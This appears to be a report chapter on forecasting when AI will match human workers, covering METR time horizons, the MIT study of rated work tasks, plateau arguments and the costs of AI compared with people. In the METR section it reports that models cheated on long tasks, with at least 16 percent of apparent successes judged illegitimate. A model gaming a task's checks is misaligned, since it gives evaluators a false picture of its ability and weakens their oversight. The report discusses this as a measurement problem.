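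Levels on different scales are not yet comparable because their calculated bases differ. The base is about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention, so moving up two levels makes success about 26 times rarer for knowledge and nearly 300 times rarer for attention. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base is close to 1, which means questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. Those two scales need new questions or new rules before anyone can use them to compare AI with people.

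After calibration, Romero and colleagues find that current AI is stronger relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, a difference that a single capability score averages over. Their method doesn't yet predict when AI will match a given human group. To do that, a forecaster would need calibrated scores on each ability for a series of frontier models, and would have to decide which abilities the job requires.

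The method also needs human results for each question, with details of who answered, but such data are rare. Most of the available questions come from tests for schoolchildren or the general public, and easy questions greatly outnumber hard ones. To set a threshold for graduates or professionals, researchers would need to give harder questions to people whose education and occupation they had recorded.

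## Forecasting from task length and workers' ratings

The time a task takes a person can also put people and AI on one scale. Unlike a percentage, task length has no ceiling, and readers already know what an hour of work is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses task length to define the time horizon. Most of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

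### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
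2. A model attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the result. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's results, p = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the model's 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.
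5. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 49 minutes. On the curve through those two points, its chance of success is 85 percent on a 30-minute task and 16 percent on a 40-hour one.

A model's success rate varies widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers. An employee who knows the code would usually be faster.

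Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
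| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The choice of success rate can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80 percent horizon. The choice also changes the forecast date. The 80 percent horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, so if horizons double every 131 days, a model will reach a given task length at 80 percent success about nine to 14 months after one reaches it at 50 percent.

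### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The next table shows the doubling times for three starting years. The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours).

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
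| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast date by 13 months. Uncertainty about the starting horizon matters about as much. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of three and a half doublings, which would take 15 months at the 2023 pace.

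The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one, and since 2024 it was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one. After METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, the estimated doubling time was about 129 days since 2023 and, according to the writer Dror Poleg, about 188 days over the whole period.

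Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates of the time horizon for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, are about 5 or 6 minutes, so models crossed most of this easier range after that date. This could explain part of the faster trend since 2024. If so, the 89-day doubling time is a poor guide to longer tasks.

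### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so if a model succeeds on most of the others, METR has almost no data for the upper part of the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 as "extremely noisy."

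The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If people would need 20 hours for tasks that METR puts at 10, every horizon in that range is half as long as it should be.

Cheating adds a third source of error. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

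*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, reports tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster should not join horizons from the new tasks to the older series, since even the smaller change in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent.

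### The MIT study of ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly programming. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a much wider range of work. The researchers began with 18,786 job tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn these into short written assignments, such as writing three bills for a table of five as a waiter whose till has broken down, or preparing a status presentation on a late software project.

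The study uses answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each assignment would take a person. They also rated answers from five models on a scale of 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version contains more than 60,000 ratings on 6,648 tasks. An answer counts as reaching a quality level below only if it does so without editing.

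| Quality | Rating needed | Share of answers | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or higher | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker | 8 or higher | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Superior | 9 | 27% | 78–91% |

The shares pool all 41 models, including small and old ones, so they understate what the best models could do in 2025. The projections use only frontier models.

None of these figures gives a date for parity, because nobody rated workers' own answers to the same assignments. An average worker would sometimes fall short of average quality, so parity at that level must be below 100 percent. It could be 60 or 90 percent, and models may already have passed it or still be years away. Rating a sample of human answers mixed in with the AI's would show where parity lies.

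The projections come from one equation:

chance of success = σ(α + δR + β log₁₀T)

R is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and T is the task's length in minutes. The logit of success rises by δ every year and changes by β with each tenfold increase in length. For frontier models at minimally sufficient quality, Mertens and colleagues estimate α = 0.438, δ = 0.411 and β = −0.308. For a model released in January 2025 and a four-hour (240-minute) task, the logit is 0.438 + 0.411 × 2 − 0.308 × 2.38 = 0.527, which is a success rate of 63 percent.

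| Task length | Model released January 2025 | Model released January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 74% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 63% | 93% |
| 24 hours | 57% | 91% |

The equation keeps the slope constant as models improve. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the slope vary with release date and found no significant change.

The study's projections can err in either direction, particularly near 100 percent, where the data are thinnest. The researchers describe them as an upper bound because progress may slow, but that label is too strong. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and a similar logit forecast for GDPval, made from models of the same period, turned out too low within months.

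### What changed between the two versions

The forecast barely changed between the spring 2026 and July versions. The spring version, which used about 17,000 ratings on just over 3,000 tasks, projected success rates of 80 to 95 percent by 2029 at minimally sufficient quality. The July range of 88 to 97 percent is higher, but it is for a year later. For tasks a few hours long, the spring version projected close to 90 percent in 2029, and the July equation gives 90 percent for a four-hour task at the start of that year.

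The doubling time changed much more, from 3.8 months in the spring to 2.7 months in the July estimates. Someone who compared only the doubling times would conclude that AI was improving about 40 percent faster than the researchers first thought.

The larger sample also dealt with a weakness in the survey. Until February 2026, workers saw the models' answers in a fixed order, which can affect ratings, but the researchers then began to randomise the order. The pooled slope is −0.36 in the fixed-order ratings and −0.24 in the randomised ones, so the newer data make the curve flatter.

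### Why a doubling time can mislead

A doubling time combines how fast models improve with how much harder longer tasks are for them. In the MIT equation, a year of progress adds δ to the logit, while doubling a task's length subtracts |β| × log₁₀2, or about 0.301 × |β|. The doubling time is the time progress needs to make up for that loss:

doubling time in years = 0.301 × |β| / δ

With the July estimates, this is 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues put the slope of METR's original data at −1.08. With that slope and the same yearly gain, the result is 0.301 × 1.08 / 0.411 = 0.79 years, or 9.5 months. The table also includes an almost flat curve for comparison.

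| Slope | Gain per year in logits | Doubling time | Task with 60% success, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.411 | 8 days | 69% |
| −0.308 | 0.411 | 2.7 months | 69% |
| −1.08 | 0.411 | 9.5 months | 69% |

A worker would see the same improvement in all three rows, nine percentage points in a year, but the doubling time ranges from eight days to more than nine months. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer the yearly change in success rate.

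It also reverses the comparison between the two studies. At a slope of −1.08, METR's doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023 requires a gain of about 0.91 logits a year. That is more than twice the MIT figure, even though MIT's shorter doubling time of 2.7 months suggests faster progress on ordinary work. A task with 60 percent success would reach 79 percent after a year at METR's pace and 69 percent at MIT's.

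Flat curves also make the horizon unstable. The spring version put the 50 percent horizon of frontier models in the second quarter of 2024 at about three hours, while the July estimates for models released in that quarter were between 20 and 45 hours. The estimated success rate on a three-hour task rose by only about eight percentage points between the versions, but on such a flat curve that corresponds to a roughly tenfold change in task length. A forecaster using the MIT data should quote success rates rather than horizons.

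### Sudden or gradual

The study's title refers to two ways AI could overtake workers. In a crashing wave, the success curve is steep, so models almost always complete tasks well below their horizon and almost always fail tasks well above it. As the horizon grows, each group of tasks quickly goes from mostly failed to mostly completed, and workers get little warning. In a rising tide, the curve is flat and success improves gradually at every length. Mertens and colleagues think METR's results look like a wave and their own like a tide.

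The yearly gain in logits determines how sudden each change would be. Going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 4.39 logits, or about 11 years at the MIT pace of 0.41 a year and just under five at METR's pace of 0.91. METR's pace could be faster still, because its slope of −1.08 is fitted to many models together, and pooling models of different ability can flatten a curve. The gaps between the 50 and 80 percent horizons in METR's data imply slopes of −1.4 to −2.2 for individual models. With a slope of −1.8, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about three years.

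Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in his essay *Horses* that steady progress can still overtake people suddenly. Chess programs improved at a steady rate for decades, but for most of the time before they overtook grandmasters, the improvement made no difference to who won. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, but ten years later the same player would have lost 90 percent.

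At the MIT pace, covering the same range would take almost exactly ten years. Jones calls that sudden and Mertens and colleagues call a similar speed gradual, so part of the disagreement is about words. Ten years is short compared with a career, but long enough for a worker to notice and retrain. However, if a firm hands over a task only once AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, success rates can rise for years without affecting the worker, and then the change can happen all at once.

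### Why the two slopes differ

The slope for all 41 models together is −0.27, and its difference from −1.08 is too large to be chance. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference.

- METR's tasks include some that take seconds, on which models almost never fail. Leaving out the shortest tasks only changes METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99.
- The MIT task lengths are workers' estimates, and random errors in them would flatten the curve. The researchers added such errors to simulated data with a true slope of −1.08. The slope fell to −0.27 only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.
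- Pooling 41 models could hide steeper curves for each one. Allowing for differences between models leaves the slope at about −0.25, and curves fitted to single models were not systematically steeper.
- Careless raters could blur the results. Workers who passed every attention check gave nearly the same slope as those who failed one.

Random rating would not explain the flattening of the slope from −1.08 to −0.27 unless about three in every four ratings were coin tosses. Near 50 percent success, the curve flattens by about the share of ratings that are random.

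The remaining explanation is that the tasks differ. A program that METR scores automatically either works or doesn't, and one early mistake can ruin hours of later work. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope would be steep if longer tasks contained many more steps that depend on each other. A training plan or a letter to a customer, however, can contain a weak paragraph and still be acceptable. In the spring version's breakdown by job family, the slope was −0.93 for personal care and service, close to METR's, but only −0.17 for office and administrative support. Most families' slopes could not be distinguished from zero. "Rising tide" therefore describes the average, and change could be much more abrupt in some occupations.

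The average could also hide sudden changes in single tasks. Suppose 100 tasks each go from certain failure to certain success overnight, but on different nights spread over ten years. The average success rate would rise smoothly, but a worker who does only one of the tasks would face a sudden change. GPT-5 either succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt on two-thirds of METR's tasks, which suggests that this could happen. The MIT study can't rule it out, because only five models answered each assignment.

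### What the MIT design leaves out

Each assignment in the study was a prompt of about 150 words that contained all the information needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models did not open files, use software or talk to anyone. This format suits some long tasks badly. One task, which workers estimated would take a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer, with selection rules, a curriculum, a budget and a plan for measuring results. A week's work would not fit in 700 words, so the rater was judging an outline.

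The word limit probably flattens the curve, because it shortens the longest tasks most. If AI only has to write a one-page answer, a "one-week" task may be little harder for it than a "one-hour" task. None of the tests comparing METR's slope with MIT's accounts for this, and it may be one of the main reasons the slopes differ. A good check would be to have models produce the full work for a sample of the longest tasks and to rate that instead.

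Selection also makes the success rates higher than they would be across all work. The screening step removed 37 percent of O*NET's tasks, mostly because a language model would save little time on them. GPT-5 also checked that a language model could complete every assignment. The sample so far has a larger share of white-collar work than the full list of occupations, and the researchers suspect that jobs whose workers are hard to recruit are also hard to automate. A success rate of 90 percent in 2030 would therefore apply only to suitable writing assignments, and it would not account for the costs of adopting AI.

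### The case for a plateau

METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, which can't continue forever. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the data available in early 2026 supported a plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve directly to the 50 percent horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

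The S-curve fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the S-curve to minimise that error, while METR minimised the error in the horizons' logarithms, which gives the small early horizons as much weight as the large recent ones. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models outside the data it was fitted to.

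METR gives a different reason for not using an S-curve. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in them can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown when it wrote this.

Ge and colleagues also offer a second model to explain the shape. In it, a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by the contribution of reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. Base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning passes its own in June 2026. Growth looks exponential because gains from reasoning take over as gains in base ability slow. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would level off. They present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say it isn't proof of a plateau.

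The simple S-curve has already proved too low. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and METR's estimate for Grok 4, released a month after that point, was 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be roughly three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 17.4 hours, with a lower limit of 8.5. METR measured it on the newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, but dividing the lower limit by 1.55 to adjust for this still leaves 5.5 hours. The exponential did better. Starting from METR's January estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and doubling every 131 days gives about 11 hours for April 2026, which is within Mythos Preview's interval.

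The two-part model is harder to test. Its projection stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then levels off, so Mythos Preview came out too early to help distinguish the two. GPT-5.6 Sol came out late enough, but its result could support either projection. Eleven hours would fit a plateau, while 71 hours would be well above METR's trend.

Other measures provide evidence against a plateau. METR's November update reports continued exponential gains on some tasks. An earlier METR report examined Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the report found that their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result covers one company and uses a different scale, so it doesn't establish what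 has happened to time horizons, but it is hard to reconcile with a general levelling-off in mid-2026.

Progress on real work may still be slower than either curve suggests. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Forecasting a date for that kind of work requires a series of results from it, because even a correct trend for METR's tasks could give the wrong year.

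## Estimating the cost of matching a worker

An employer choosing between AI and a person needs to know what finished work costs from each. AI companies instead publish prices per token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

### Why a price per token is not a price for work

The bill for a task depends on how many tokens of each kind the model uses. A coding agent rereads the same files and messages at every step, and providers give a large discount on this repeated text, called cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens in such runs at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90 to 94 percent of the tokens but 27 to 38 percent of the spending. The model's output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens but at least half of the spending. Multiplying all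 the tokens by the output price would overestimate the bill by a factor of 15 to 20.

The cost of a task can also rise even when a developer cuts one of its prices. Anthropic charged 75 percent less for storing text in the cache with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Claude Fable 5. But the newer model cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, up from $3.14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The total rose because the model's answers and reasoning had become more expensive.

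Even a published cost per task may leave out failures. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, averages the cost of completed runs, excluding runs that crashed and tasks the model never completed. That is reasonable for comparing models' token use, but an employer also pays for runs that crash. Suppose a firm pays $2 for each of ten runs, two crash, and the firm accepts the results of five. Each accepted result cost $4, twice the average for a completed run, not including the cost of checking the results.

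An employer needs to know the cost per accepted task, which is total spending on runs, review and repair divided by the number of tasks whose results the employer accepts.

### The review-and-repair formula

In a simple workflow, AI tries each task first, a person reviews the result, and a person redoes the task if the AI failed. Every task ends with an acceptable result, so the average cost per accepted task is:

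cost = run + review + (1 − success rate) × human cost

Suppose a run costs $2, a review costs $40, a person would charge $200 for the task, and the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the person does the task whenever the AI fails, the expected cost is 2 + 40 + 0.3 × 200 = $102. The run alone costs 1 percent of the person's fee, but the whole workflow costs about half of it.

The AI is worth trying only if the workflow costs less than the person. Setting the two equal gives the break-even success rate:

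break-even success rate = (run + review) / human cost

Here the break-even rate is 42 / 200, or 21 percent. Below that rate, the firm would save money by giving every task to a person from the start.

| Success rate | Cost per accepted task | Compared with $200 for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $222 | 11% more expensive |
| 21% | $200 | the same |
| 50% | $142 | 1.4 times cheaper |
| 70% | $102 | 2.0 times cheaper |
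| 90% | $62 | 3.2 times cheaper |
| 100% | $42 | 4.8 times cheaper |

In this example, free tokens would save only $2 per task, while either raising the success rate from 70 to 80 percent or halving the review time would save $20.

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, 3 tasks in 100 go out with a fault and people redo 27. If each fault costs the firm $1,000, the average cost per task rises from $102 to $126. The formula also treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a person can often repair a draft faster than they could do the task from scratch.

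### What GDPval's cost figures include

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that frontier models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. That comparison counts only the model's running time and token bill, not the time people spend supervising the model, asking for changes and fitting the result into the firm's other work.

The paper behind the benchmark also estimates the savings after review and repair, using the same formula. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the time experts said each task needed, 404 minutes on average, by the median wage for the occupation, which gave a human cost of $361. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to review a task the first time they assessed it, at a cost of $86. A run counted as successful if the grader preferred its result to the professional's work.

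The table shows how many times cheaper each model makes the work. A number below 1 means using the model costs more than leaving the task to the expert.

| Model | Success rate | Run alone | One try, then a person | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

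A GPT-5 run cost $361 / 474, or about 76 cents, so one try costs 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307. Dividing 361 by 307 gives GPT-5's cost saving of 1.18 times. The time saving is smaller, at 1.12 times. A model has to succeed about 24 percent of the time to break even, and GPT-4o fell short of that. Using it would have raised the cost of the work, even though its runs were about 11 times cheaper than GPT-5's.

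The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model fails some tasks every time, further attempts at those tasks only add reviewing time. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate, if anything, underrates the models, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and become quicker at reviewing. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

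The savings have grown since then because success rates have risen. At GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, trying the model once makes the work about 2.6 times cheaper. A model that succeeded every time would make the work 4.2 times cheaper, because the firm would still pay for the review. To approach a hundredfold saving, the firm would have to stop checking most of the work.

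A firm may also accept work that loses the comparison. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing entries "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If a firm rejected only those, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82 percent instead of 39, and trying it once would cut the cost of the work by a factor of 2.4. But the firm would be buying somewhat worse work, so this would no longer be the cost of matching the expert.

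About 3 percent of the losing entries contained catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes. A $20,000 mistake that gets past the reviewer once in 100 tasks adds an average of $200 to the cost of each task, more than twice the cost of the review. The estimates also understate the cost of human work, because they omit the time firms spend checking it and the chance that the expert's work is also unusable.

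### Stating the human cost

GDPval's $361 is a wage, as is the human side of the 49-fold cost gap in the accountant study. An employer pays more than that. A full estimate has four parts:

- the wage of the group named in the forecast, divided by the hours that its members spend on productive work;
- benefits, such as employer payroll taxes, pension contributions, health insurance and paid leave;
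- overhead, such as office space, equipment and management, but only what the firm would save if the person did not do the work;
- training, including the supervisor's time, divided over the years the person is likely to stay.

The next table adds up these costs for an imaginary graduate who works 1,600 productive hours a year. For the first six months, the graduate produces half as much as a trained colleague, which wastes $22,500 of the firm's spending, and supervision costs another $7,500. The graduate stays for three years, so the $30,000 training cost averages $10,000 a year.

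| Included | Yearly cost | Per productive hour |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $60,000 | $37.50 |
| Plus benefits | $78,000 | $48.75 |
| Plus overhead | $90,000 | $56.25 |
| Plus training | $100,000 | $62.50 |

The full cost is about two-thirds higher than the salary alone. The people who review and redo the AI's work also have benefits and overhead, so the estimate should include their full costs too. If all human costs in the $200 example double, the workflow costs 2 + 80 + 0.3 × 400 = $202, compared with $400 for a person. The saving in dollars roughly doubles, but the workflow still costs about half as much.

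Setting up an AI system also costs money, since someone has to connect it to the firm's files, write instructions and test it. A comparison that includes the cost of training a graduate should also include these setup costs, divided by the number of tasks the system will do before the firm replaces it.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what GDPval's highly experienced professionals cost. A cost estimate for graduates should use graduates' pay and the time they would need, which may be longer than the time experts need.

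### Why published price trends disagree

A forecaster needs a trend in AI prices to predict the cost of a future run, but the published trends differ greatly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports research from MIT FutureTech. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index like the ones statistical agencies use for computers. Epoch AI also has an older estimate based on token prices.

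| Source | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | Price per token of a model that reaches a set score | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to answer a question at a set score | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a set score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark with frontier models | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
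| Zhu | Price per token at a set capability, across models on sale | 1.7 times cheaper |

The two results from Gundlach and colleagues concern different prices. Suppose the best model this year scores 60 percent on a benchmark and costs $1 per question. Next year, a small model scores 60 percent for 12 cents, while the new best model scores 75 percent for $5. The price of scoring 60 percent has fallen about eightfold, even though using the best model now costs five times as much.

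To measure the fall, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest prices available at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, the fall ranged from 1.7 times a year for the lowest scores to 31 times for the highest. A single rate of "5 to 10 times" can therefore be far off for a particular level of performance.

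Rising spending also affects ordinary forecasts of when AI will match people. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall, so if the overall trend reaches parity in two years, an employer with a fixed budget might wait four. Higher spending contributed much less to progress on the mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model and settings that reach a given score, counting every token used. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent per quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent per quarter two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until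 competitors catch up.

Zhu's rate is so much lower partly because it describes the whole market, including models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would ignore. The index uses models' list prices and capability to estimate how the price of the same capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. It fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in two months when new models arrived, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026. Zhu warns against using the rate as a forecast.

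The lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than Epoch AI's, so the difference between the cheapest model and the whole market does not fully explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also cover different periods and scores. Zhu's figures are prices per token, so they do not include the savings when a newer model answers the same question with fewer tokens.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but the data were too weak to show whether it was rising or falling. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so Zhu could not use them to test Epoch AI's result. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task finding that appeared in the paper's first version.

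For a buyer who is free to switch models, the rates of 5 to 13 times a year are the most relevant, but they may not last. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of only about 3 times a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar figure of 3.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that prices also fall because developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. Competition's contribution to the decline is limited because profit margins can only shrink so far.

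### First parity and affordable parity

A parity forecast needs one date for when any system matches the human group, regardless of cost, and another for when a system does so for less than the group's members cost.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, in late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle on a high-effort run of its o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. A year later, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Pro performed similarly at about 1/390 of the cost, which would be about $8 per puzzle if the comparison starts from $3,000. If a person would solve a puzzle for $20 and the AI price fell at a steady rate, AI would have become cheaper than the person about ten months after the o3 preview, even though its performance had been good enough from the start.

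For work that needs review, the formula gives the most a firm can pay for a run before a person becomes cheaper:

affordable run = success rate × human cost − review

If a human costs $200 per task, reviewing the AI's output costs $40, and the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, the AI breaks even at $100 per run (0.7 × $200 − $40). If a run costs $3,000 when AI first reaches parity, its price must fall 30-fold. The wait in years is ln 30 divided by the natural log of the factor by which the price falls each year.

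| Price falls each year by a factor of | Wait for affordable parity |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years |
| 1.7 | about 6.5 years |

Doubling all human costs raises the most a run can cost to $200 and brings the date forward by about three months at the fastest rate in the table and five months at a rate of 5. If the review costs more than the success rate times the human cost, using the AI costs more than using the worker, even if the run is free.

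The philosopher Toby Ord argues that high running costs could be a lasting problem. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Ord thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning, so the gains depend on paying for more computation on every task. Developers can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but not the cost of this extra computation. At its time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 fails half the tasks it attempts. Ord estimates that it cost about $350 for each hour these tasks would take a person, which is more than a person would charge.

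Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these costs can be high at first but are unlikely to last. Ord's analysis covered only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how much the cost of the same performance later fell. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or roughly five per year.

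Epoch AI gives the example of AI first becoming able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold each year, the same task will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold each year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, it will cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on less familiar work. A price trend based on benchmarks may therefore underestimate how long AI will take to match a worker at an affordable price.

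Ord's argument is mainly about the first date, and Epoch AI's reply is about the wait until the second. Both can be right. A forecaster who extends a frontier trend and then applies a small model's price will get a date that is too early.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that frontier models are becoming less affordable. It argues that they cost more to run because they now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of the human cost, and that this share has not increased. The tasks a model completes may be the ones that need the least computation, so the share could be higher if failed attempts were included.

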